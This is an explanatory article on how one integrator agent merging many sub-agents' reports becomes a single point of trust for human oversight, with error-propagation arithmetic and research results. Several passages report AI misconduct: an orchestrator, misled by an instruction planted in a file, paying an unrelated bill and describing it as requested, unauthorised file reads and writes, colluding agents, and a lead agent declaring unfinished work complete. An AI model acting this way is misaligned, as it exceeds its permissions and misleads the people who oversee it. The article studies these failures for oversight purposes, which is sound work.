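# Oversight when one AI agent merges and reconciles the work of many

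## How one agent comes to combine the work of many

Many AI systems now divide a large task among several agents and have one agent, the integrator, combine what the others return. The person who set the task usually reads only the combined result. Oversight, in the sense of people seeing what an AI system did and being able to correct it, therefore depends largely on the integrator. It can omit or reword what the other agents returned, or settle a disagreement between two of them, and the finished text may not show it.

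An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task by "autonomously using tools in a loop", in the words of Anthropic's engineering article *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. An agent looking for a bug reads a file, runs a test, looks at the output, opens another file, and continues until it judges the job finished. What it has read and written sits in its context window, the span of text that the model can take into account at once. Engineers measure that span in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

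### Why developers split long tasks

A long enough task overflows the context window, but the model's recall of what is in the window gets worse well before that point. Anthropic calls this decline "context rot". Part of the cause is the architecture, which relates every token to every other token. With n tokens there are n² pairs, so ten times as many tokens make a hundred times as many pairs. The decline is gradual and less severe in some models than in others, but it occurs in all of them.

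A developer can address this within a single agent by having the model summarise its own history and continue from the summary, or by having it keep notes in a file. The developer can also split the task among sub-agents, which are AI agents that each do one part of a larger task and report the result to another agent. A sub-agent starts with a clean context window and may use tens of thousands of tokens, but according to Anthropic, it often reports back with a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. A report can also be an answer or a piece of code, and it usually comes without the full record of how the sub-agent reached it.

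Splitting a task among agents also lets a system put more effort into it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (13 June 2025) compares a single agent running on Claude Opus 4 with a team in which Opus 4 led sub-agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. The team did 90.2% better on the company's internal research test. Both models are long out of date, but the engineers' explanation is still useful. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many. The comparison is therefore good evidence that splitting lets a system do more work than fits in one context window, but much weaker evidence that several agents reason better together than one does alone.

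The same engineers warned against dividing a task when all the agents need the same context or when the parts depend heavily on one another.

### One run from question to answer

Anthropic's research system provides a simple example of a full run. Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. The single agent failed on this question because it ran its searches one after another.

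First, a lead agent divides the question. It plans an approach and saves the plan to memory outside its context window, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

The lead agent then assigns the parts. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a commentary on the engineers' article, quotes their list of what each sub-agent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The lead agent typically starts three to five sub-agents at once. Early versions sometimes started fifty for a simple query.

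The sub-agents work in parallel, each in its own window. Each one searches the web, evaluates the results and searches again. When it finishes, it reports its findings to the lead agent.

The lead agent must then reconcile the reports, combining several partial and perhaps conflicting accounts into one. It also decides whether it has enough material. If it finds a gap, it can create more sub-agents or change its strategy, and the process repeats.

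The system then passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which looks for passages in the source documents that support the claims in the text. The user receives the answer with citations that link to these web documents. The citations help a reader check claims that the lead agent kept, but they don't show which findings it dropped.

### The integrator and its neighbours

The lead agent in that run does two jobs. As orchestrator, it divides the task, assigns the parts and decides when the work is done. As integrator, it combines the sub-agents' results into one. The same agent often does both jobs, but it doesn't have to. The distinction matters for oversight because a bad orchestrator sends agents to look in the wrong places, while a bad integrator can get the result wrong even when every sub-agent looked in the right place and reported accurately.

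The integrator's work consists of merge decisions, which are choices to keep, alter, combine or reject something in a report. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies, gives the example of a "marketing director" agent that hands parts of a campaign to agents for research, design, copywriting and media planning. This supervisor then combines their outputs, resolves any conflicts between their recommendations and prepares the client's proposal. If the research agent's findings count against the copywriter's slogan, the supervisor decides which to follow, and the client sees a coherent proposal rather than the conflict behind it.

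An integrator also differs from a voting rule and from an outside reviewer. A vote follows a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the ballots can recount them and get the same answer. A language model that combines the same reports a second time may produce a different text. A reviewer approves or objects to a finished result, while the integrator writes that result.

In the hierarchical systems that Anthropic describes, a sub-agent can have sub-agents of its own, and the supervisor deals only with the team leader, unaware of any further delegation. The integrator may therefore receive a report that looks like one agent's finding but is another integrator's summary of five agents' findings.

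### Ways of merging

A short notation covers all the cases:

y = Agg(q, r1, ..., rn)

Here q is the task, r1 to rn are the reports of the n sub-agents, and Agg is the aggregation rule, the procedure that combines these reports into one result, y.

The simplest rule is selection. Several agents attempt the same task and the integrator picks one attempt, so y equals one of the reports. Any fault in y therefore came from a sub-agent. The integrator can still choose badly, but anyone who has all n attempts can compare the chosen one with the rest.

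Under a voting rule, y is the answer that enough of the reports share. Anthropic recommends using voting to check code for security flaws. Several agents examine the same code under different prompts, and the developer sets how many votes raise an alarm. A threshold of one vote catches the most flaws but raises the most false alarms, while requiring unanimity raises the fewest false alarms but misses the most flaws. Voting requires the agents to have answered the same question about the same thing.

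The research system above combines reports by written synthesis. A model reads q and all the reports and composes a new text, y. No simple formula gives y, and a sentence in y may not correspond to any sentence in the reports. Developers use synthesis because this freedom can join findings about different matters into one argument, but it also makes the result hard to trace. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed methods for training teams of agents and treated aggregation as one of five decisions an orchestrator makes, along with when to create a sub-agent, whom to give the work, how to communicate and when to stop. The two methods he lists for training aggregation both rely on summaries by a language model, which he calls "lossy and uncalibrated" because they discard information and do not track how uncertain each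 sub-agent's claims are. Among the 84 works he collected, he found no aggregator that explicitly models that uncertainty.

Programmers have an older way of merging, for code. Each agent works on its own branch, a separate copy of the project, and then submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared version. Here each report is a set of edits. Software can combine edits to different parts of the code automatically, but when two agents have changed the same lines, somebody has to choose. (A clean merge is no guarantee either: two edits in different files can each be fine and still break the program together.)

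Agents vary considerably in how well they combine work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the 80-agent runs, agents on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 kept up a high merge rate while its agents worked on shared code. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents reconciled their changes well or that they had little to reconcile. The games were poor with every model, so successful merging did not indicate a good game. Developers are now building tools to help agents combine their work. *Agent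 swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) discusses a version control system made for agents, in connection with swarms at the coding company Cursor that built the SQLite database from scratch.

The full record of what the first sub-agent did, w1, includes the files it opened, the tests it ran, and the ideas it gave up. The report r1 is a short extract from w1. Whatever the rule, Agg takes only the reports as inputs. An integrator could in principle ask for the full records, but reading them all would fill its context window with the material that the split was meant to keep out, so it usually works from the final reports alone.

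### The present scale

The product with the largest disclosed team in Zhang's survey, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, runs up to 300 sub-agents through 4,000 coordinated steps. Research systems have gone much further. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 autonomous agents had worked on it. (There is a dispute about how OpenAI got there so fast, which Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* covers.)

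According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started, and sent 2.7 million messages in that time. Reading those messages at one per second would take a person about a month without sleep. Partway through the run, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group of agents, and then prompted groups with what it produced. The group that found the solution had received such guidance.

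People can trust the theorem without reading the messages because the system also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Most tasks that people give to teams of agents don't end in a proof that a computer can check.

In a test from August 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same prompt, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then made the final decision on whether each submission was new and valid. The arbiter was an integrator in a narrow sense, since it accepted or rejected findings but had not divided up the work.

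With Mythos Preview as the model, this swarm found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21. These counts overstate the difference between the methods, because the swarm used about 27 million tokens against 6.5 million, and roughly half of its flaws lay outside the core directories to which the independent agents were restricted. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. More importantly, only 12 flaws were found by both methods. Each missed flaws that the other found, so how a system divides the work also determines which findings reach its integrator.

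### Twenty reviews and one recommendation

A company might, for example, have twenty sub-agents review a new version of its payment system before release, one for each module. The modules handle card details, refunds, currency conversion and other tasks. An integrator reads the twenty reports and writes a single recommendation on whether to release, and a manager acts on it.

In the notation, q is "Is this system ready for release?" and the reports are r1 to r20. Suppose nineteen sub-agents find no problems in their modules, and the one on refunds reports that a retry after a lost connection can pay a customer twice. A vote would favour release nineteen to one, which is absurd because the nineteen never looked at refunds. Selecting the best report would give the manager a review of only one module. That leaves written synthesis, in which the integrator must judge how serious a double refund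 is and how much space it deserves.

If each of the twenty sub-agents goes through 50,000 tokens and writes a 1,500-token report, the reviews total a million tokens and the reports 30,000. The integrator, who reads the reports, has read the equivalent of 3% of the work. The manager, who reads a one-page recommendation of perhaps 500 tokens, has read 0.05%. These figures are illustrative and in line with the ones Anthropic gives.

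Suppose the page reads, "All twenty modules reviewed. No blocking issues. Recommended for release." The manager would get this same page if the refund module had no fault, or if the sub-agent missed the fault. The manager would also get it if the sub-agent noticed the double payment but left it out of its report, if the integrator read about it and judged it too rare to matter, or if the integrator lost the finding while shortening thirty thousand tokens to five hundred. A person who reads only the recommendation can't tell which of these happened.

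## What makes the integrator a single point of trust

The manager in the payment example depends on the integrator because nobody else looks at how twenty reports became one page. This makes the integrator a single point of trust, meaning a component whose honesty and competence the whole result depends on. A component fits this description if it could do its work badly or dishonestly without anyone or anything else noticing before somebody acts on the result.

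Whether a component is a single point of trust depends on its position in the system, so the same model can be one in one system and not in another. When OpenAI's agents wrote their Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, nobody had to trust the agent that put the pieces together, because a computer checked every step. If nobody else reviews refunds, the refund sub-agent is also a point of trust, but only for refunds, while the integrator is one for all twenty modules.

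### Trust, breakdown and delay

A single point of trust is easy to confuse with two older engineering terms. A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops the whole system, and a bottleneck is a component that limits the whole system's speed. If the integrator crashes, the manager gets no page. If it takes a day to read each report, the manager gets the page in three weeks. The manager can tell that something is wrong in both cases, but not when the integrator leaves out the double refund, because the page still arrives on time and looks like any other.

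An agent built on a language model can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the consequences of an early bad decision may only show many steps later. A traditional program raises an error at the point where it fails.

The remedies also differ. A standby copy deals with a crash, and faster hardware may relieve a bottleneck, but neither helps with trust. The standby integrator never takes over if nobody notices that the first one is wrong, and a faster integrator still gives the manager the same wrong page.

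### The powers that can sit in one agent

If the manager sees only the merged page, the agent that merges the work is a single point of trust, even if it does nothing else. The same agent often has up to five other powers, and each adds something it could get wrong without anyone noticing.

The orchestrator may word the subtasks. If it asks the refund sub-agent to confirm that the module passes its tests, the sub-agent can honestly do so without ever testing what happens when the connection is lost. The merge would then be accurate, but the recommendation would still be wrong. The company could instead write the twenty instructions itself or have a separate planning agent write them.

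The integrator may also route messages, deciding which agent sees what. The retry fault may be serious only because the ledger module records every retry as a new payment. The sub-agent working on the ledger could confirm that quickly if someone told it about the fault. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) examines a design in which sub-agents work independently and do not know the others exist, so they cannot compare findings or notice when one goes missing. A shared forum, like the one in Anthropic's search for security flaws, takes away much of the integrator's control over what agents see.

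If the integrator decides when the work is finished, it can stop too early and still truthfully write that the reports contain no open questions, because it never asked for the extra test that would have raised one. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version of Cursor's coding system in which an independent judge agent decided after each round whether the work was complete.

Merging is the hardest power to delegate, because some agent or rule must produce the one page. The company could run two integrators on the same reports and compare their pages, but two copies of one model may well make the same omissions.

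An integrator that can also act on the result could release the payment system itself, and the manager would read about it afterwards. And if it is the only one that tells the human what happened, the manager may not learn that anything went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, report a run that shows how these two powers work together. A user had asked for an address change and nothing else. An instruction planted in a file led five agents to read an unrelated bill for 98.70, and after they had discussed it, all five recommended paying. The orchestrator, which alone could make payments, paid the bill and then described the payment as part of what the user had asked for. (A single agent that read the same bill only changed the address.)

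Other components could take over two of the integrator's six powers: releasing the result and giving the account of what happened. The manager could keep control over release, and ordinary software could list which sub-agents ran and what each one returned. Moving the account is probably the most valuable change, because an independent account gives people a chance of finding errors in the other five.

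### When researchers compromised the orchestrator

The run with the unpaid bill comes from a larger study in which Liu and colleagues tested whether multi-agent debate makes a system more resistant to attack. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. An orchestrator then decides on the final answer.

They divide the system into three layers. The orchestration layer contains the task, the orchestrator's instructions, the rule for assigning work, the aggregation rule, and the write tools, which can change a file or send a payment. The agent layer contains the debating agents' instructions and roles. The resource layer contains what the agents consult, such as files, emails, web pages and the descriptions of their tools. Each attack changes only one layer.

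The benchmark has 356 tasks, from which the researchers made 3,958 test cases. Of the tasks, 200 are questions with a known answer, 56 are office, travel and banking jobs, and 100 are harmful requests. The standard set-up has five debating agents and one orchestrator, all running on OpenAI's gpt-4o, with one round of debate. Every task runs once with the attack and once without, and a wrong answer counts against the system only if the run without the attack got it right.

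Liu and colleagues tested a compromised orchestrator on 100 questions, with a different set of malicious instructions for each kind of damage. Every previously correct answer became wrong. Unauthorised reads or writes occurred in every task, and the median run used 181% of its normal tokens. When three of the five debating agents colluded on a wrong answer instead, they spoiled 28% of answers.

All five debating agents were honest in the compromised-orchestrator test, but their honesty made no difference. In the earlier notation, y = Agg(q, r1, ..., rn), a compromised orchestrator can replace Agg with a constant, so that y is the attacker's answer whatever r1 to rn contain and however many honest agents there are. The debating agents could recommend a change to a file, but only the orchestrator could make one, so it didn't need their agreement. The orchestrator also worded the agents' tasks,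 and the honest agents made the unauthorised reads because the orchestrator instructed them to open the forbidden files. After the orchestrator had decided, no agent had a chance to see the final answer and object.

The 100% figure follows almost directly from the test's design. Liu and colleagues call the result unsurprising and use the test partly as a baseline for what direct control of the system can do. It measures the damage once an orchestrator is compromised, but not how often that happens. They tested the newer GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra only against colluding agents, so a newer orchestrator might refuse some of the malicious instructions. They also tested longer debates only with colluding agents, where one, two and three rounds gave error rates of 28%, 27% and 33%. Extra rounds could hardly help against an orchestrator that ignores their results.

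An orchestrator can disregard good reports without being malicious. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, with four sub-agents each. One sub-agent had a risky goal and the other three served the user. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it, with a range from 48% to 100% depending on the model and the software around it.

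These tasks are designed as traps, so the percentages describe hard cases rather than ordinary work. Acting on the risky response did not always lead to harm, and the systems that did so most often were among those with the least harm at the end. Still, in most of these runs someone had given the orchestrator the information it needed. In the payment example, a correct report on the double refund protects customers only if the integrator uses it.

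### How often the orchestrator is at fault

To learn how often orchestrators go wrong in ordinary use, researchers read the records of failed runs and identify what caused each failure, because tests with planted faults cannot measure this.

Most of this work starts from MAST, a taxonomy of failures that Cemri and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from 150 records of runs, with expert annotators who agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven popular frameworks. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying the work. One of the 14 is ignoring another agent's input, as an integrator does when it overlooks a report.

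MAST classifies failures by kind, so it doesn't show what share of them the orchestrator causes. It is also based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents that each keep their own private context. Some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't occur among those agents. "Delegation without integration", the nearest equivalent to ignoring another agent's input, occurs in both settings.

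In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted failures by which agent caused them. They built four systems, for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with a GPT-4o orchestrator and two to four executors, which are sub-agents that carry out single tasks. People labelled each failure by hand. The orchestrator caused 67.7% of failures on average and the majority in every system. Its share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from the search agents.

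There are two reasons to be careful with that number. Zhu and colleagues used two categories of error, planning or routing errors for the orchestrator and tool errors for the executors, so an executor that used its tools correctly but drew the wrong conclusion doesn't clearly fit either one. They also observed that an orchestrator can often compensate for an executor's mistake by rearranging the work. That gives the orchestrator more to do, and some of the failures that follow count as its own.

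Such a count also depends on the rule for assigning blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures from three systems and had experts label the component responsible for each failure and the step that decided it. The experts first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases together.

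Their rule assigns blame to the component that acted at the step where failure first became inevitable. Suppose the refund sub-agent wrongly reports that retries are safe. If the integrator has explicit instructions to check each report against the code and doesn't, the integrator is at fault, because the failure was still avoidable when the report arrived. If its instructions are only to summarise, the sub-agent is at fault. The same page and double refund can therefore be blamed on either agent, depending on a line in the integrator's instructions.

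*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that many failures have several plausible causes and no single correct one. That seems right especially for merged results, which often fail only when a weak report is combined with a careless merge. Zhu and colleagues' count supports the claim that orchestrators cause a substantial share of failures, but it doesn't show how large that share is in other systems.

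Any such count also depends on someone knowing that the run failed. Benchmarks usually come with correct answers, but the manager has none to compare the page with. Even when someone knows a run failed, the source of the failure is hard to find. The best methods that Chen and colleagues tested on complete records identified the right component about two thirds of the time and the right step about a third of the time. They did worse when the records left out the inputs each agent had received.

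### How well current models do the job

Blame is one measure of an orchestrator, and skill is another. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, and it saw only part of the material, so it had to work through its sub-agents. GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The weakest model, a small one from the Qwen family, scored 25.2. (The average combines eight different ways of scoring, so 50 does not mean half the answers were right.)

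Two of the tasks focus on merging. In one, sub-agents read different papers and the orchestrator turns their work into a long survey article. In the other, sub-agents search the web and the orchestrator uses their results to fill in a table. GPT-5.4 scored 48.2 on the articles and 38.7 on the tables, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7 and 31.7. Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how each orchestrator worked. Grades for combining results were consistently lower than grades for dividing the task or assigning the parts, and weaker models tended to do worst there.

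Zhu and colleagues measured something closer to the manager's concern. They call it faithfulness, meaning the orchestrator's ability to understand and use what the executors returned without making things up. Every model they tested scored between 58 and 70, and GPT-5 scored 62.5. Longer reasoning seemed to make orchestrators worse. When set to reason less, GPT-5 used about 69% fewer tokens and got 30% of its steps right instead of 25%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model's own reasoning crowds out the reports it is supposed to read.

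OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably too low for today's best systems. SwarmBench has only eight tasks and one software framework, and a language model did part of the grading. The finding that models are worse at merging work than at dividing and assigning it is more likely to last, though nobody has shown that it holds for the newest models.

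Practice seems to help. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 written lessons from earlier runs, its score rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on the articles and from 38.7 to 41.6 on the tables. A more skilled integrator makes fewer mistakes, but it remains a single point of trust because the manager can't tell which pages contain them.

### One gate or many

If so much depends on one agent, a natural response is to do without it. There are good arguments for keeping it, however.

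The main reason is that some faults don't belong to any single part. The refund module may retry correctly and the ledger may record correctly, but the customer still gets paid twice because the ledger treats a retry as a new request. Each sub-agent could honestly approve its own module. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole. The integrator is the obvious place for that check because it receives all twenty reports.

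A central agent also makes the result consistent. Twenty reviewers may disagree about what counts as a blocking issue, and an integrator can apply one standard to all their reports. If it is honest and careful, it can also catch errors in the reports. The merging is easier to inspect too, because one agent's decisions are easier to find than decisions spread over hundreds of agents.

Cursor's experience supports part of this case. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes hundreds of agents working on a single project. In one run, they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, mostly because they were waiting for access to the file. A different method of access reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided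 difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

The same account is also the best-known argument on the other side. Cursor had added an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, and Lin reports that it "created more bottlenecks than it solved". His later article describes hundreds of workers whose work all had to pass through one gate. Changing the integrator's instructions did not help enough, and the engineers removed the role. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

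An earlier version failed in another way. One lead agent planned, explored, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged the outputs and judged when the work was finished. It did not merge the workers' changes properly, and it declared the project complete when it wasn't. Lin attributes this to the agent having too many roles at once. That is one engineer's reading of his own system, not a controlled experiment, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that orchestrators lose track as material piles up. It is also a reason to divide the six powers even if the integrator is honest.

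In Cursor's final design, planners own parts of the project and can create sub-planners for smaller parts. Each worker changes its own copy of the code and sends its planner a report of what it did, its concerns and any deviations. Over a week, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits, or saved changes, per hour.

Lin shows that the integrator was a bottleneck, but he gives no error rates with and without it, so it is unclear whether removing it let more errors through. Once it was gone, the workers made the merge decisions themselves. That suits code better than written findings, because a compiler or a test will often expose a bad merge of code, whereas nothing comparable will flag a sentence that is missing from a recommendation.

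Cursor also accepted errors that a payment company might not. When the engineers required every commit to be fully correct, a single small error could halt the whole system because many agents would all try to fix it. So they allowed a low, steady rate of errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon. The browser was a research project that Cursor did not intend for outside users. Lin suggests that such a system needs a final pass before release, in which an agent takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it. The check then happens at the end of the work instead of at every change, and somebody has to trust the agent that does it. In the payment review, the integrator's page is already the final pass, so the company has no later step to which it could move the check.

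## How errors pass through the merging step

An integrator can correct an error in a report, let it through, or add one of its own. How often each happens, and how the orchestrator divided the work, determine whether the merged result is more reliable than the original reports. If twenty sub-agents each review a different module, one wrong report can make the recommendation wrong, but if five all review the refund module, the integrator can use four correct reports to overrule a wrong one.

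### When every sub-agent does a different part

Suppose each report on the payment system has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, such as a missed fault, and one such error is enough to make the recommendation wrong. Each report is then right with probability 0.98. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that an error in one report makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all twenty are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, about 0.67. The probability of at least one error is what remains:

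1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

Sub-agents that are right 98% of the time therefore hand over a flawed set of reports about one time in three. An integrator that only pastes the reports together passes this risk on unchanged.

Now let the integrator catch and correct 60% of the errors. An error reaches the page only if a sub-agent makes it and the integrator misses it, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 for each report. The chance that at least one error survives is

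1 − 0.992^20 ≈ 0.15

So the check cuts the risk by more than half. But the integrator also writes the page, and it may misread a correct report or attach a finding to the wrong module. Let a be the probability that it adds an error of its own. The probability that no error gets past the check and the integrator adds none is (1 − a) × 0.992^20, or about (1 − a) × 0.85. Pasting the reports together gave a correct result with probability 0.67, so the integrator is no better than pasting once a reaches about 22%.

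With n parts, an error rate of p in each and a catch rate of d, the general formula is

P(error in the result) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p(1 − d))^n

For the twenty payment reports, different catch rates give these figures:

| Errors caught (d) | Chance of an error in the result if the integrator adds none | Rate of own errors (a) that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 5% | 32% | 2% |
| 25% | 26% | 10% |
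| 60% | 15% | 22% |
| 90% | 4% | 31% |

An allowance of 22% sounds generous. It shrinks quickly as the catch rate falls, though, and an integrator that catches one error in twenty does net harm if it makes a mistake of its own on more than about one page in fifty. (Losing a finding altogether counts as a mistake here too.)

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a general bound from the same reasoning. Banu defines the amplification factor A as the chance that the combined result fails, divided by the chance p that a single agent fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so with n workers the combined result fails with probability at most np, and A is at most n. If a central agent detects a share d of the errors, each worker contributes at most p(1 − d), and A is at most n(1 − d).

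For the payment review, these bounds are 20 without a check and 8 with one, and the exact values are 16.6 and 7.4. Banu also gives a smaller example, in which three agents each draft part of a software change with a 10% error rate. The merged change is faulty 27.1% of the time, and a reviewer who catches half the errors reduces that to 14.3%. The theorem has no term for errors that the central agent introduces, so it makes a central agent that rewrites what it receives look more reliable than it is.

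All of this arithmetic rests on independence, and it matters where the independence fails. If the sub-agents' errors cluster, the chance of at least one error actually goes down. In the extreme case where the twenty reports are always all right or all wrong together, that chance is 2% instead of 33%, although a bad run then contains twenty wrong reports. Clustering between the sub-agents' errors and the integrator's misses is more dangerous. Banu gives a formula for this as well. If m is the checker's average miss rate and ρ is the correlation between an error and a miss, then

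P(error and miss) = pm + ρ√(p(1 − p)m(1 − m))

The first term is the 0.008 from before. A correlation of 0.1 adds nearly 0.007, which raises the chance of an error on the manager's page from 15% to 26%. At about 0.175, the highest correlation these rates allow, the integrator misses every error the sub-agents make and the risk is back at 33%, even though its average miss rate is still 40%.

Such correlation is likely when the integrator runs on the same model as the sub-agents, since an argument that convinced one copy may convince the next. Banu cites an older experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A catch rate that a developer measured on other errors may therefore overstate how often the integrator catches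 the errors that matter.

### When several sub-agents answer the same question

The company could instead give the refund module to five sub-agents and ask each whether it is safe to release. The classic result for this case is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is independently right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority vote of three or more voters is right more often than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and adding voters makes it worse.

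With five agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

If 21 agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But if a question is hard enough that each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time. Agents that are right 70% of the time on average may well face questions of both kinds, and voting lowers accuracy on the hard ones.

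The gain also depends on the agents making different mistakes. Correlated errors, the mistakes that several agents tend to make together, take it away. A simple model shows how fast. Suppose that with probability ρ all five agents give the same answer, as if they were one agent, and that otherwise they answer independently. (In this model ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' being right.) The majority is then right with probability

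0.70ρ + 0.84(1 − ρ)

With five agents, the merged answer is right 84% of the time when ρ is 0, 77% when it is 0.5 and 70% when it is 1. At 1, the company pays for five reviews that together are no more accurate than one. Adding agents helps little. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number would be right only 85% of the time, about the same as five independent agents.

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop", though nothing in the task called for that name and they could have chosen almost any other. In a separate writing workshop, agents in several runs independently titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and model. When these are the same or similar, the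 agents will mostly act alike, and a bad decision by one is likely to be a bad decision by many.

A branch name isn't a mistake, so the 18 out of 30 is not an estimate of ρ, and there is no way to get one from it. It does show that agreement among copies of a model can be weak evidence. If people who had never met wrote down the same arbitrary phrase, an observer would look for a common source. An integrator that reads eighteen matching reports should consider the same explanation before it treats them as eighteen confirmations. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. But the sub-agents in one company's review often do share a model and a prompt. (They may also agree on purpose, which is a different problem.)

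An integrator that writes a synthesis has the same problem, but the problem is harder to see because the integrator may write with more confidence after reading five similar reports.

### Following one error through the system

Agents can also share an error because they read the same wrong input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by planting factual errors in a question-answering task. Either every agent that received the shared input saw the error, or only one agent did. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including voting, debate and a hierarchy.

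Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error reached all the agents, and by roughly 2 to 4 points when it reached only one. In one arrangement where agents exchanged messages widely, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%. The smaller losses are reassuring only for systems in which other agents hold the correct information, and in the payment review no other agent has the information needed to correct the refund report.

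Yu and colleagues also built a model, REPA, that predicts how far a planted error will change the final answer. They run a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with the error. A language model then compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task. For each agent, the researchers fit two matrices:

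change in input = A × (planted change and changes in earlier agents' messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

A describes how much of an upstream change gets into what the agent reads, and M describes how much of what it reads gets into what it writes. To make a prediction, REPA starts from the planted change and works through the agents in the order they run. Each agent's predicted output becomes part of the next one's input. The total effect on the final answer is the sum of the effects along every route by which the error can reach it.

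With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose a false claim changes the refund report by 1, half of that change reaches the integrator's input, and the integrator passes 0.4 of any change in its input to the page (its M is 0.4). The page then changes by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the ledger sub-agent also read the refund report, and its own report adds 0.3 to the change in the integrator's input, the page changes by another 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total of 0.32. Errors shrink when M is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, so the integrator's M roughly measures whether merging helps.

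Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that had not been used to fit it. They ranked the test conditions by predicted effect and compared this ranking with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means identical order, and the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. A regression straight from the planted error to the final answer reached 0.47, so the structure of the system does help predict where errors end up. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the three models, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler regression.

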